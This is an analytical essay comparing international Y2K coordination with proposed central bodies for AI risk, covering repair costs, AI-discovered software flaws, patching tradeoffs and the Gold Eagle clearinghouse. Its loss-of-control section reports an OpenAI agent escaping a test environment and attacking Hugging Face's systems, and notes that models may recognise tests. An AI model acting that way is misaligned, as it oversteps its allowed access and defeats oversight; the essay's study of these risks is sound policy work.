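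The committee later concluded that there had been too little time for top-down regulation except in industries that were already heavily regulated. Insurance, investment and banking, which were among those industries, were the furthest ahead in early 1999, when 95 per cent of banks, thrifts and credit unions had satisfactory ratings from federal regulators. Regulation may have helped, but financial firms also depended more than most on date calculations, so they had a stronger reason to start early.

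### The International Y2K Cooperation Center

In December 1998, more than 120 countries sent representatives to a meeting on Y2K at the United Nations. Koskinen guessed that half of them did not know exactly what the problem meant. The representatives wanted a body to coordinate the national efforts, and two months later the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened with World Bank funding. It worked under the UN's auspices, which gave it some standing with governments, but it was not an official arm of the UN or the World Bank, which spared it their usual delays. It closed in March 2000.

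The International Y2K Cooperation Center was a global clearinghouse for information. According to its final report (2000), it sent a bulletin about every ten days to over 400 people in more than 170 countries, helped to organise 45 regional conferences and ran a website of over 3,000 pages. During the date change, 159 countries used its system to report whether their power, telephones and other services were working. The Center's staff wrote that it "did not solve the Y2K problem" but helped the people who did to work more efficiently.

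Very little money passed through international channels. Rich countries gave poorer ones just over $100 million for Y2K projects, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. Together, that was just over 0.1% of the $200 billion that the Center thought private organisations had spent. Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and pressed local suppliers and utilities to keep up, which may have done more for some countries than any government did. The Senate committee thought that forecasters had underestimated these companies' influence.

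### What the repairs cost

Estimates of the total differ by more than a factor of two.

| Source of the estimate | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | about $100 billion | |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | $150–225 billion | |
| International Data Corporation (IDC), a research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | | $200 billion, private organisations only |
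| A Newsweek journalist | | $500 billion |
| Thomas | | $300–500 billion |

The lower figures are not independent of one another. Koskinen explained in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview with the US government's Office of International Information Programs, that people got to $200 billion by assuming that the Commerce Department's figure for US spending was nearly half of the world total. He thought that the larger numbers did "not correspond to reality". Thomas admits that his range rests on little evidence.

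Y2K costs are also hard to define. Koskinen estimated that in 20 to 25 per cent of cases federal agencies took the chance to replace an old system with a better one. Many companies did the same with systems they would have replaced within two or three years anyway, so counting the whole price as a Y2K cost overstates what the fault cost them. Other purchases were a waste. Thomas recalls suppliers who forced customers to upgrade by refusing to certify equipment they knew contained no clock.

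### What went wrong

Hundreds of failures came to light after 1 January 2000, nearly all of them minor. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down. Godiva's chocolate shop in New York lost all its systems, including the tills, for three hours. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a hundred years' rental of one film. A system that warns pilots of dangerous wind failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. The Pentagon could not process data from some of its intelligence satellites, which Thomas blames on a botched Y2K repair.

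In the most harmful case Thomas describes, a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000. More than 150 of them received wrong test results, and some whose babies were at high risk of Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

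Some failures certainly went unrecorded. Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, told Congress that the government could not make private companies report their problems. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, even though reliable news services had reported many there. According to *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan required institutions to report every glitch, while most other countries may have collected only the serious ones. Comparing countries by their number of small failures is therefore almost useless. But nobody could have hidden a national power cut, so the absence of large failures is much better established.

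### The case for waiting

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, wrote newspaper articles in 1998 and 1999 arguing that the danger was overblown. Quiggin (2004) concludes in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. He accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems and that a few critical systems needed thorough treatment in advance. He thinks organisations should have chosen "fix on failure" for the rest, repairing a system only after it broke.

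Quiggin begins by noting that software has always had faults and that organisations have learned to work around them. Where failure would be intolerable, engineers avoid relying on a single complicated program. The gates at a level crossing, for example, drop shut if the power fails. People feared embedded chips because nobody could repair them without tearing out the equipment, but Quiggin points out that any chip that needed the right date would have failed the first time it lost power and its clock reset.

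Quiggin also thinks the events of 1999 should have settled the question. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and other systems were already processing dates in 2000. The Gartner Group expected 35 per cent of failures to happen in 1999 and 65 per cent from 1 January 2000 onwards, so about twice as many should have followed. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

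This is a good argument against the predictions of collapse, but it does not rule out serious failures. If failures occur independently, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in a year when three are expected. An expected three in 1999 would mean between five and six in 2000, and a few failures of critical systems could do a lot of damage. Owners also had reason to start with the systems that would have to handle the new dates soonest, so a quiet 1999 is weaker evidence about the systems they had left until last.

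The argument also came too late to save most of the money. By IDC's estimates, the United States spent $134 billion on Y2K in total, including $34 billion in 1999. If these figures are comparable, switching at the start of 1999 to fixing systems only after they failed could have saved at most about a quarter of the cost.

Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries and companies that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Countries in Eastern Europe did almost nothing, by Quiggin's account. In the United States, a survey found that more than 40 per cent of small businesses planned to take no action. None of these countries or businesses suffered noticeably more than those that had spent heavily.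 The Council explained the small businesses' results by saying that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. Quiggin replies that if they could fix the problems that quickly, waiting to fix systems until they failed had worked.

Quiggin then questions two explanations for why countries that started late fared well. The first is that they had fewer computers that could fail. He says this may be true of very poor countries but is absurd for Italy, and that countries with older computers should have had more trouble with two-digit dates. The second is that they benefited from research and repairs the United States had already paid for. He doubts this could have helped much if, as the experts had insisted, countries had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why, if it did help, Australia did not wait too.

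### What testing found

Thomas argues that the repairs prevented many failures, and he has a long list of faults that engineers found before the deadline. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out. Operators of a Swedish nuclear reactor ran the same test in 1998, and the computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Koskinen said Los Angeles County had estimated that about 60 per cent of its intelligent systems would have stopped.

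These examples show that consultants did not invent the bug. They don't show how much harm it would have done, because a test ends when the system fails. At Chrysler, somebody could presumably have forced a door and reset the clock, and the plant might have lost a day's production, but failing to shoot down an enemy aircraft would have been more serious.

Waiting to fix a system until it fails is most attractive when the failure is obvious, harmless at first and quick to repair. The failure in the hospital tests was none of these. The computer kept producing plausible results, so nobody knew there was anything to fix until after the harm was done. Large financial systems could also have taken far too long to repair, since a bank can hardly close for a year while programmers look for the mistake. The New York Stock Exchange had spent seven years on its Y2K project, and Koskinen said that the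 big banks could never have finished if they had waited until early 1999.

For embedded chips, by contrast, later evidence strongly supported Quiggin. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts told the Senate committee to expect 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 brought the estimate down to 0.001 per cent. If 30 to 50 billion chips were in use, as Koskinen believed, the expected number of failures fell from roughly a billion to a few hundred thousand. Quiggin had reached the right answer by reasoning, but people in charge of power stations in 1998 were reluctant to rely on such reasoning before anyone had tested the chips.

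### Judging a disaster that did not happen

Well-prepared countries would have had a quiet 1 January 2000 whether their repairs averted a catastrophe or there was none to avert. Their uneventful night is therefore almost no help in deciding between Thomas and Quiggin, so the comparison with unprepared countries matters a great deal.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to make that comparison fairer by dividing each country's 1999 Y2K spending by its number of telephone lines. The result was $318 for Sweden, $195 for the United States, $97 for Italy and $2 for Bulgaria. The Center argued that the countries that depended most on computers had spent proportionately more. Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States, which suggests it did not ignore the problem.

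But the index leaves out spending before 1999, which made up most of the American total. Dividing the whole $100 billion among the same 172 million telephone lines gives about $580 a line, six times Italy's figure for 1999. Some Italian companies must have started earlier too, so the true gap is probably smaller. Telephones are also a poor guide to how many computers a country has, particularly one like Bulgaria. The index weakens Quiggin's comparison somewhat but doesn't refute it.

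Other things may also have protected the unprepared. Some set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year, while others ran equipment by hand or had extra staff standing by. Umpleby (2001) notes that people had switched off a lot of equipment on New Year's Eve. According to one report, electricity use was a third of its normal level, which left plenty of spare power when some generating equipment failed. Some of these precautions cost very little, which supports Quiggin's argument that the world could have managed with less spending.

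A better test would compare organisations that had repaired their software with similar ones that had not repaired the same software. Two of the recorded failures come close to this. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash software charged some customers' cards more than once. And 872 healthcare providers sent the Medicare programme at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, most of which officials traced to providers that had not upgraded their systems. So unrepaired systems did fail, but the failures were only a nuisance. However, these systems were fairly simple, and no major bank left its systems unrepaired to provide a comparison.

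All the main witnesses have something at stake. Thomas sold Y2K services. Koskinen, the Senate committee and the International Y2K Cooperation Center were judging their own work, and all three concluded that the effort had been necessary. Quiggin was defending predictions he had made in print. The witnesses are more credible where they concede points that do not suit them. Thomas agrees that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and Quiggin agrees that critical systems were worth repairing.

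Koskinen and Quiggin partly answer different questions. Koskinen said that the world as we knew it would have ended if everyone had stopped work two years before the deadline. Quiggin asks whether a much smaller programme would have done nearly as well. Both could be right. The evidence most plausibly suggests that large financial and administrative systems and a limited number of industrial controls were worth repairing, and that much of the money spent on other chips and on simple office systems was wasted. How much was wasted is unknown. When Quiggin wrote, Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government had accounted for the programme in a 17-page report with no analysis of costs and benefits.

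Quiggin's explanation for the overspending complicates the theory that actors neglect shared risks. It suggests that they may take too much care if enough blame falls on those who fail to act. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if anything broke, while one who repaired everything could attribute the lack of failures to the repairs. The threat of lawsuits strengthened the incentive to overspend, especially in English-speaking countries. Koskinen more or less confirms this, saying that after a major failure no company could have offered the excuse "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

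### Whether coordination made repair cheaper

Coordination could help even if most of the danger was imaginary. In that case, the most valuable thing a clearinghouse could do was to tell people what they did not need to fix. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts. Engineers at first feared that date-sensitive chips would make lifts stop, and spent about a year on tests before concluding that lifts were safe. Anyone who started later could skip the tests. In mid-1999 the American chemical manufacturers' association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure that listed the few systems in a chemical plant that were at risk and explained how to repair them.

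Repairing software also became much cheaper. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, the price fell to a few cents as automatic repair tools improved. The US Social Security system had over 50 million lines, which would have cost $50–100 million to repair at the 1996 price and perhaps $1.5 million at three cents a line.

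Given these savings, the answer to Quiggin's question is that Australia might well have done better to wait. But if every country had waited, there would have been no tools or test results to wait for. The Center found that the early starters were those who depended most on technology and could not risk a delay. They paid to discover what was dangerous, and everyone else could use the results, so this is another case of the best-shot problem.

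It is harder to say how much of the saving came from the central bodies. Software companies developed the repair tools because they could sell them, and trade associations and individual firms published much of the advice on their own websites. The central bodies contributed legal protection, a list of contacts in each country, and meetings where members who had done nothing would be embarrassed. Even a small effect would have been worthwhile, since cutting the American bill by just 1 per cent through shared information would have saved a billion dollars.

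Forecasts also improved. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) wrote that it could not predict what would happen, because "The data simply does not exist." Government Executive (1999) reported that by December the International Y2K Cooperation Center was forecasting many errors but only a moderate impact. The Center later found that the national coordinators had almost always predicted their own countries' results better than outsiders had. The Senate committee had distrusted such self-reports, comparing them to students grading their own tests. But the coordinators had reason to be cautious, because everyone would know on 1 January if they had been too optimistic.

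Coordination may also have pushed some costs up. The Council ran two "Y2K Action Weeks" to urge small businesses to do more, though many would probably have been fine doing nothing. Koskinen says he advised small firms and developing countries to find out what was really at risk instead of buying everything new. Still, a body whose job is to get everyone ready has little reason to tell people they have done enough. Quiggin suggests officially assigning someone to argue the other side, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" once did against candidates for sainthood. He doubts this would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but thinks it might have reduced it.

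## Whether the Y2K precedent carries over to AI

The central bodies that dealt with Y2K mostly collected information, held meetings and embarrassed organisations that fell behind. The critical repairs got done, although hardly anyone had the power to order private companies to make them. Anyone who argues from this that similar bodies would work for AI has to show that AI shares the features that made the approach work, but not that the two problems are alike in other ways.

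Some differences between Y2K and AI could mean that AI needs more central control than Y2K did. A clearinghouse could help a lot with Y2K because the owners of faulty systems already wanted to repair them and mainly lacked information. If AI developers know about a danger but profit from leaving it alone, more information will not change much, and somebody may need the power to compel them to fix it.

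Y2K is also a single case, so nobody can compare it with a version that lacked the deadline or the President's Council to see which mattered. If Quiggin is right that most of the danger was imaginary, the coordinators would have looked successful whatever they did. Researchers can only consider how each feature plausibly helped.

### Seven features of the Y2K problem

"AI risk" is too broad to compare with Y2K as a whole, so the table covers two very different parts of it. One is ordinary software flaws that AI models help people find. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

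| Feature | Y2K | Software flaws found by AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 1 January 2000 | None; a flaw becomes urgent when an attacker could find it | None that anyone can date |
| Known fault | Yes, two-digit years | Yes for each flaw already found, no for the rest | No, researchers disagree about the likely causes |
| Known repair | Yes | Usually, though some old systems cannot take it | No agreed repair |
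| Testable result | Mostly, by setting the clock forward | Partly; tests can check a repair but cannot prove that no flaws remain | Weakly; good behaviour in a test may not last |
| No adversary | Yes | No, criminals and hostile states look for the same flaws | Unclear; the system itself might work against the repair |
| Nobody gains from the fault | Nearly | No, attackers gain | No, developers sell the capability that creates the risk |
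| Mutual dependence | Strong | Strong | Everyone shares the harm, but few can put pressure on a developer |

The deadline hurried people along and gave them a reason to report their readiness honestly. It also made the central bodies easy to close, because they soon had nothing left to do.

Because the fault and its repair were much the same everywhere, one organisation's discovery was useful to thousands of others. Sharing it was also safe, because the date triggered the fault. The International Y2K Cooperation Center could put its advice on the web without helping anyone trigger the fault early.

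Consultants and suppliers profited from fear of the bug, but this pushed their customers towards too much repair. A company that sells frontier AI has an incentive to do too little repair on its own models. This is probably the most important difference for the question of authority, because firms that depended on one another pressed each other for repairs only as long as none of them wanted to keep the fault.

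### What people take from Y2K

Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, is more interested in how Y2K came about than in whether AI could end the world. A US federal data standard of 1968 specified six digits for a date, leaving two for the year, and a national standard of 1971 also allowed six-digit dates. Both standards allowed four-digit years where the century mattered. In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" with two-digit years, and in 1979 he warned that programs might fail in 2000. The concern became widespread only in the late 1990s, when even people who never touched a computer depended on computers for their electricity and wages. Loeb thinks that AI is now entering banking, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry in the same way, for efficiency and savings, and that talk of doomsday may distract people from this.

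The essay gives no reason to think the more extreme risks are unlikely, but the history it recounts should worry anyone who wants a central body to write standards for AI. Official standards helped make the two-digit year normal. They may only have endorsed what programmers were already doing to save storage, but they made the habit look safe. If one regulator required every AI developer to use the same safety method, any hidden weakness in that method would affect them all. But a standards body that had insisted on four digits in 1971, when there were few programs to change, could have prevented much of the trouble. Early standards are easier to adopt, but the people writing them know less about what will go wrong.

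Some people who worry about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, see Y2K as a success to repeat, a rare case of countries acting together before a disaster. They contrast it with the slow response to Covid-19 in early 2020. Y2K was easier, probably because a company could set a clock forward and watch its own system fail, whereas no government could see its future death toll. Companies also had about three years to budget for a one-time repair, while the pandemic required everyone to change how they lived within weeks and for an unknown period. Alignment looks more like Covid-19 in both respects, because developers cannot preview the failure and would have to repeat the safety work for each new generation of models.

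Others cite Y2K as a reason to ignore warnings about AI, since experts predicted chaos and little happened even in countries that had done little to prepare. But Quiggin's case against the Y2K spending rested on facts about Y2K, such as how little went wrong in 1999, that have no bearing on AI. Quiggin's suspicion of people who profit from alarm does carry over, because AI companies now warn about software flaws and sell the tools for finding and fixing them. Lee (2026) remarks in *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down* that one might accuse them of being arsonists who come back with a bucket. But outsiders can check whether a reported flaw is real more easily than they can check a forecast about future AI systems.

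People compared Y2K with computer security long before today's AI. In 2000 Bruce McConnell, who had directed the International Y2K Cooperation Center, wrote in CIO's *Shared Problems, Shared Solutions* that the global security risk was "like Y2K without a fixed date". He expected a network of national contacts, shared advice and partnerships between governments and companies to help again. Bosch, in *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation*, points out that governments cooperated on Y2K despite the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir, and considers whether similar cooperation could protect information networks.

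McConnell saw some of the difficulties. The clear fault and immovable date had given the Y2K work its urgency, and businesses might not want to tell regulators about their own weaknesses. By the time he wrote, the network of Y2K coordinators had become one of government IT officials from over 100 countries. Its first project was to review computer-crime laws and write a guide to best practice, which was useful but much more modest than helping the world repair its software by a set date.

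### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

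Anthropic's figures for the first seven weeks, which Aspen Digital reports, show that flaws were found much faster than they were fixed. In a scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws, of which reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real and serious. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about roughly 530, and the maintainers had fixed 75, or about one in seven of those reported to them and fewer than one in twenty of those confirmed. Some of the reports may have been only days old when Anthropic counted, and Anthropic has not published the underlying data. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up, which suggests that recent reports don't fully explain the backlog.

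After a fix is written, it still has to be installed on every computer that runs the faulty program. Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter, says in an interview in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026) that installing a patch usually breaks something, because no two organisations' systems are the same. Y2K teams had this problem too, but they could choose when to do the work and spend months testing it.

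Software flaws closely resemble the Y2K problem in several ways. Each flaw has a definite location and usually a definite repair. Thousands of organisations use the same open-source components, so one good patch can help them all, as the tests on lifts did during Y2K. An organisation that has patched its own systems can still suffer if a supplier hasn't.

Repair may also become cheaper, as it did during Y2K, because AI models can write patches as well as find flaws. Lee notes that AI companies offer free help with the bugs they discover. This will help less with checking and installing patches, which also took up much of the time during Y2K.

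The biggest difference from Y2K is the presence of attackers. Publishing a Y2K fault helped only the people who wanted to fix it, but publishing a security flaw also helps people who want to exploit it, and even the patch gives them a clue about where to look. According to Aspen Digital, attackers on average start to exploit a flaw less than a day after its disclosure, while the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of those under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. The first figure covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, so it overstates the danger from a typical flaw. But when attackers do want to use a flaw, an organisation that is slow to fix it may be less safe after the disclosure than before.

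A clearinghouse for security flaws therefore has to disclose them in stages, first to the maintainers, then perhaps to the operators of power grids and banks, and to everybody else once a patch is ready. Somebody has to decide who is told early, and those left out are at a disadvantage. Under Glasswing, a private company made this decision. A public body would at least have to answer for its choices, but it would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws that any intelligence service would want.

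This also limits Bosch's idea. Countries on bad terms could exchange advice about Y2K because neither side could use the advice to attack the other. They can still share finished patches, which protect whoever installs them. Sharing unrepaired flaws requires much more trust, because each side would have to believe the other would rather fix a flaw than exploit it.

Early access gives defenders a rough deadline. The British AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the frontier. If the same gap held for Mythos, which some organisations got in April, attackers would be able to download something similar some time between August and November. When a stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders face a new deadline.

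According to Lee, people had logged over 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by late November, more than in the previous two years combined. Most of the flaws were presumably there already, so the rise does not mean that software got worse. Perlroth describes them as a debt built up over years of careless programming. If AI tools clear old flaws faster than programmers (and AI models) write new ones, the number of flaws could eventually shrink and the emergency would pass, but nobody knows whether it will. For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, business and AI, who all expected constant cyberattacks over the next 18 months. A central body for software flaws would probably need permanent staff and funding, whereas the Y2K bodies closed before they could become entrenched or captured.

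Who pays is different too. A bank that repaired its Y2K faults paid for the work and got most of the benefit. The maintainer of a popular open-source program may be one volunteer, while thousands of companies benefit from the repairs. Money and skilled help would do more than an order to work faster, which would be useless and might make the volunteer quit.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit so many large American organisations that some people suspected a coordinated attack. In The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026), Senator Mark Warner instead said that flaws discovered by AI had put great pressure on companies and governments to make fixes, which strained systems not built for such rapid change. If so, the repair effort had itself become a shared risk. Hochstein's *Incidents in the news*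 (2026) gathers the reported causes of nine incidents. The table adds details from the organisations' own statements and news reports.

| Organisation | Date | Reported cause | Security fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 Nov | Hidden defect from a July update, exposed by heavy load | Not reported |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 Nov | Flood of network traffic, partly from a site receiving a new router | No, equipment upgrade |
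| Workday | 13 Nov | Backup systems wrote to live databases | Not reported |
| Anthropic | 13 Nov | Not published | Unknown |
| United Airlines | 16 Nov | Not published | Unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 Nov | Software bug in its own hardware systems | Not reported |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 Nov | Patches to the programming language PHP | Yes |
| Apple | 17 Nov | Internal update | Not reported |
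| Marriott | 17 Nov | Not published | Unknown |

Four of the nine organisations traced their trouble to an upgrade, an update or a patch, but only the NSA has explicitly tied it to fixing security flaws. Toropin and Tucker (2026) reported in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* that the agency at first spoke of "routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, then said that some systems had not come back up after the PHP patches. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that even in this case it was unknown whether AI or people had discovered the flaw.

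The theory of a rush to patch does not fit Microsoft's outage very well, because the faulty update had run without trouble for over three months. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that load tests had missed the defect because they focused on servers with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. On 12 November, traffic from Teams moved to the servers that also handled email. Microsoft (2026) adds that planned maintenance had reduced capacity and that North American traffic was at its peak. As each overloaded server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, and within two hours over 80 per cent of the servers were down. Microsoft had tested the update and still missed the defect, so even ordinary software offers a "testable result" only to a degree.

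Two FAA radio sites flooded the agency's network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, disrupting radar and radio at 17 of the 22 main control centres, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). A contractor was installing a new router at one of the sites, in Arkansas. The FAA blames its old network rather than the modernisation programme and is still looking for the root cause. It has switched off the function involved on about 60 similar routers. Y2K coordinators also hoped to use one failure to protect everyone with the same equipment, but this is much easier when a single body owns all of it.

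Some accounts go further than the published causes. Thompson concludes that the week's failures resulted mostly from defensive patching, and VandeHei and Allen write that most of them appear to have come from efforts to secure systems. Hochstein notes reports that bank executives and the NSA were telling Congress the same. The executives may know things they haven't published, but an executive would also rather attribute an outage to diligence than to an ordinary mistake.

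The cluster may have been bad luck. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Mark Giles of Ookla, the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, who saw "a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector records slightly more than one large American outage a week on average, and that week it recorded four. If large outages happen independently at a rate of 1.2 a week, about 3 per cent of weeks will have four or more, which is one or two weeks a year. Two other weeks in the past year had more than four. Large outages have also become rarer since about 2022. Downdetector counts complaints about outages and does not record their causes, so none of this rules out a link, but the number of outages alone is not good evidence for one.

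November therefore supports only the modest claim that a repair can seriously damage an important system, as happened at the NSA and, during Y2K, at the Pentagon.

### When to install a patch

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that organisations must now install patches as soon as they are available, because attackers are already using the flaws they fix. Lee quotes him as adding, "That's going to create instability." Whether an organisation should accept that instability depends on numbers that differ for each one.

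Suppose ten days of testing would cut the chance that a patch crashes a system from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. During those days, the unpatched system faces a 0.2 per cent daily chance of a break-in, or about 2 per cent in all. If a break-in would do as much damage as a crash, the organisation should test first, because testing removes 4 percentage points of risk and adds only 2. If a break-in would do ten times as much damage, the added risk is equivalent to 20 points of crash risk, and the organisation should patch at once. It should also patch at once if attackers have started to use this flaw and the daily chance has risen to 2 per cent. The chance of a break-in over ten days is then about 18 per cent, which outweighs the benefit of testing even if a break-in would do no more damage than a crash.

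These numbers are invented, but they show why a single order such as "patch within three days" would be wrong for many organisations. They also show why it would help for a clearinghouse to report which flaws attackers are using and which patches have crashed other systems, since an organisation can hardly work out either by itself. Lee suggests that federal agencies could also coordinate the timing of updates where possible, as a city plans road closures. This would stop several connected systems from failing together, but attackers could still exploit the systems waiting to be updated.

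The case for orders is stronger where much of the damage from a break-in would fall on other people. A water company that counts only its own losses may spend ten days testing a patch that its customers would prefer it to install today. The US government's current directive on urgent flaws binds only federal agencies, as the president's Y2K orders did. That limit mattered less during Y2K, because private companies were in a hurry anyway and most could manage the work. Many water companies and hospitals may not have the staff to patch quickly even if ordered to, so they would need help as well.

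Y2K therefore supports a permanent clearinghouse for software flaws, with restricted access to unrepaired flaws and funding for the people who write fixes. It gives less support to controls on the models themselves. In the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, a former official of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, argues that the White House's proposal to vet models before release was aimed at the wrong chokepoint for infrastructure operators. Vetting could still keep a dangerous tool from attackers for some months, but the delay would help only if people used it to repair their systems.

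### Loss of control

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking tasks when an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, escaped from the test environment. Aspen Digital reports that it spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. The agent seems to have been doing the kind of hacking the test asked for, but on systems it was not meant to attack. The incident falls far short of humans permanently losing control of an AI system, but it does show a developer losing track of what its model was doing.

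The fit with Y2K is much worse here. A programmer could fix a two-digit date by finding the faulty line and changing it. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so nobody wrote the lines that make it misbehave, and researchers disagree about which kinds of training would make a much more capable model dangerous. Developers do have partial measures, such as monitoring what a model does, limiting its access to other computers and training it to refuse certain requests. These measures are worth having, but they resemble windowing, which worked only within a certain range of dates. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be before they stop working.

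Testing is also weaker for AI. Engineers could check for Y2K faults by setting a system's clock forward, but they can't put a model into a future in which it controls something important and could get away with misusing it. A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. The test itself can also be dangerous, as it was for Hugging Face.

The commercial incentives also differ. No customer in 1999 would have paid extra for a two-digit year, but customers do pay for AI agents that can work for days without supervision, and the same ability makes an agent harder to stop if something goes wrong. Developers will take some precautions without being told to. But where a precaution makes the product less useful or gives a rival a head start, they may be in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two firms that faced a price of 220.

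Large customers could press AI developers to take more care, as customers and auditors pressed firms during Y2K. But they would need some evidence of safety to ask for, and a certificate would be of little use unless it was based on a test that people trust.

The Y2K precedent still supports centralising some of the work on loss of control. Researchers who find a partial remedy can save others from having to look for it, as the early starters on Y2K did, and a shared record of incidents would help them see which failures recur. With such a record, Hugging Face might also have learned sooner whose agent was in its systems. But Y2K gives no reason to expect developers to adopt a costly remedy voluntarily once someone finds one, because the Y2K coordinators never faced that test.

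The Y2K precedent also offers no experience of deciding whether to delay, because nobody could postpone 1 January 2000. AI developers can postpone training or releasing a model, and until researchers agree on a fix, an order to wait is one of the few strong measures a central authority could take. Whether the authority should have that power depends on how well it would judge when to use it and on what would be lost by waiting.

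## Proposed central bodies and the precedents they follow

Proposals for central AI bodies vary widely in the powers they would grant. The most modest would have a body gather and share information. The power to order a delay falls about halfway up the range. The most ambitious proposals would have a group of governments build frontier AI together and perhaps eventually stop anyone else from doing so. Nearly all the proposals copy an institution that already deals with something else, such as epidemics, new drugs or nuclear fuel, and some of these precedents suit AI much better than others.

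### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The United States already has the most modest kind of central body, a clearinghouse for software flaws. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave the Treasury 30 days to form it. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports from several industries.

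Under the order, the clearinghouse first coordinates who scans which software, so that companies and agencies do not all search the same programs. It then checks that the reported flaws are real, ranks them by urgency, and coordinates repairs and the distribution of patches. In August the government launched a Gold Eagle tool that spots duplicate reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Suppose four companies each report 100 flaws in the same program, and 60 flaws appear on every list while the rest appear on only one. The maintainers would receive 400 reports about 220 flaws, so removing the duplicates would cut their reading by nearly half.

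They would still have 220 flaws to fix, and the order does little to help with that. It told the White House budget office to look for grant money for people developing AI tools that detect flaws, although the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down lacked time to repair them. It also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which may help a small water company more than a ranked list of flaws would. Experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first, according to *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026).

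SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. The President's Council on Y2K worked the same way but, unlike Gold Eagle, did not hold a list of secrets that an attacker could use. The Treasury has to consult the National Security Agency, which both defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones, so a company might worry that the agency would rather exploit a flaw than see it fixed. At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

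The choice of the Treasury also puzzled people. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) could not see what expertise the department had in the area. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) suggest in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the reason may be the Treasury Secretary's large role in AI policy after Mythos.

Gold Eagle deals with software flaws rather than misbehaving AI systems. A company whose agent breaks out of a test would report it through the early-warning system that the Super Intelligence Force is planning. Such a report embarrasses the company, whereas reporting a flaw in someone else's software mostly makes the finder look good. A clearinghouse for AI incidents will therefore probably need either a legal duty to report or strong protection for those who do.

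### A registry of crisis plans

A clearinghouse can alert everyone to an emergency and still leave them not knowing what to do next. To close this coordination gap, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would collect everyone's plans in advance.

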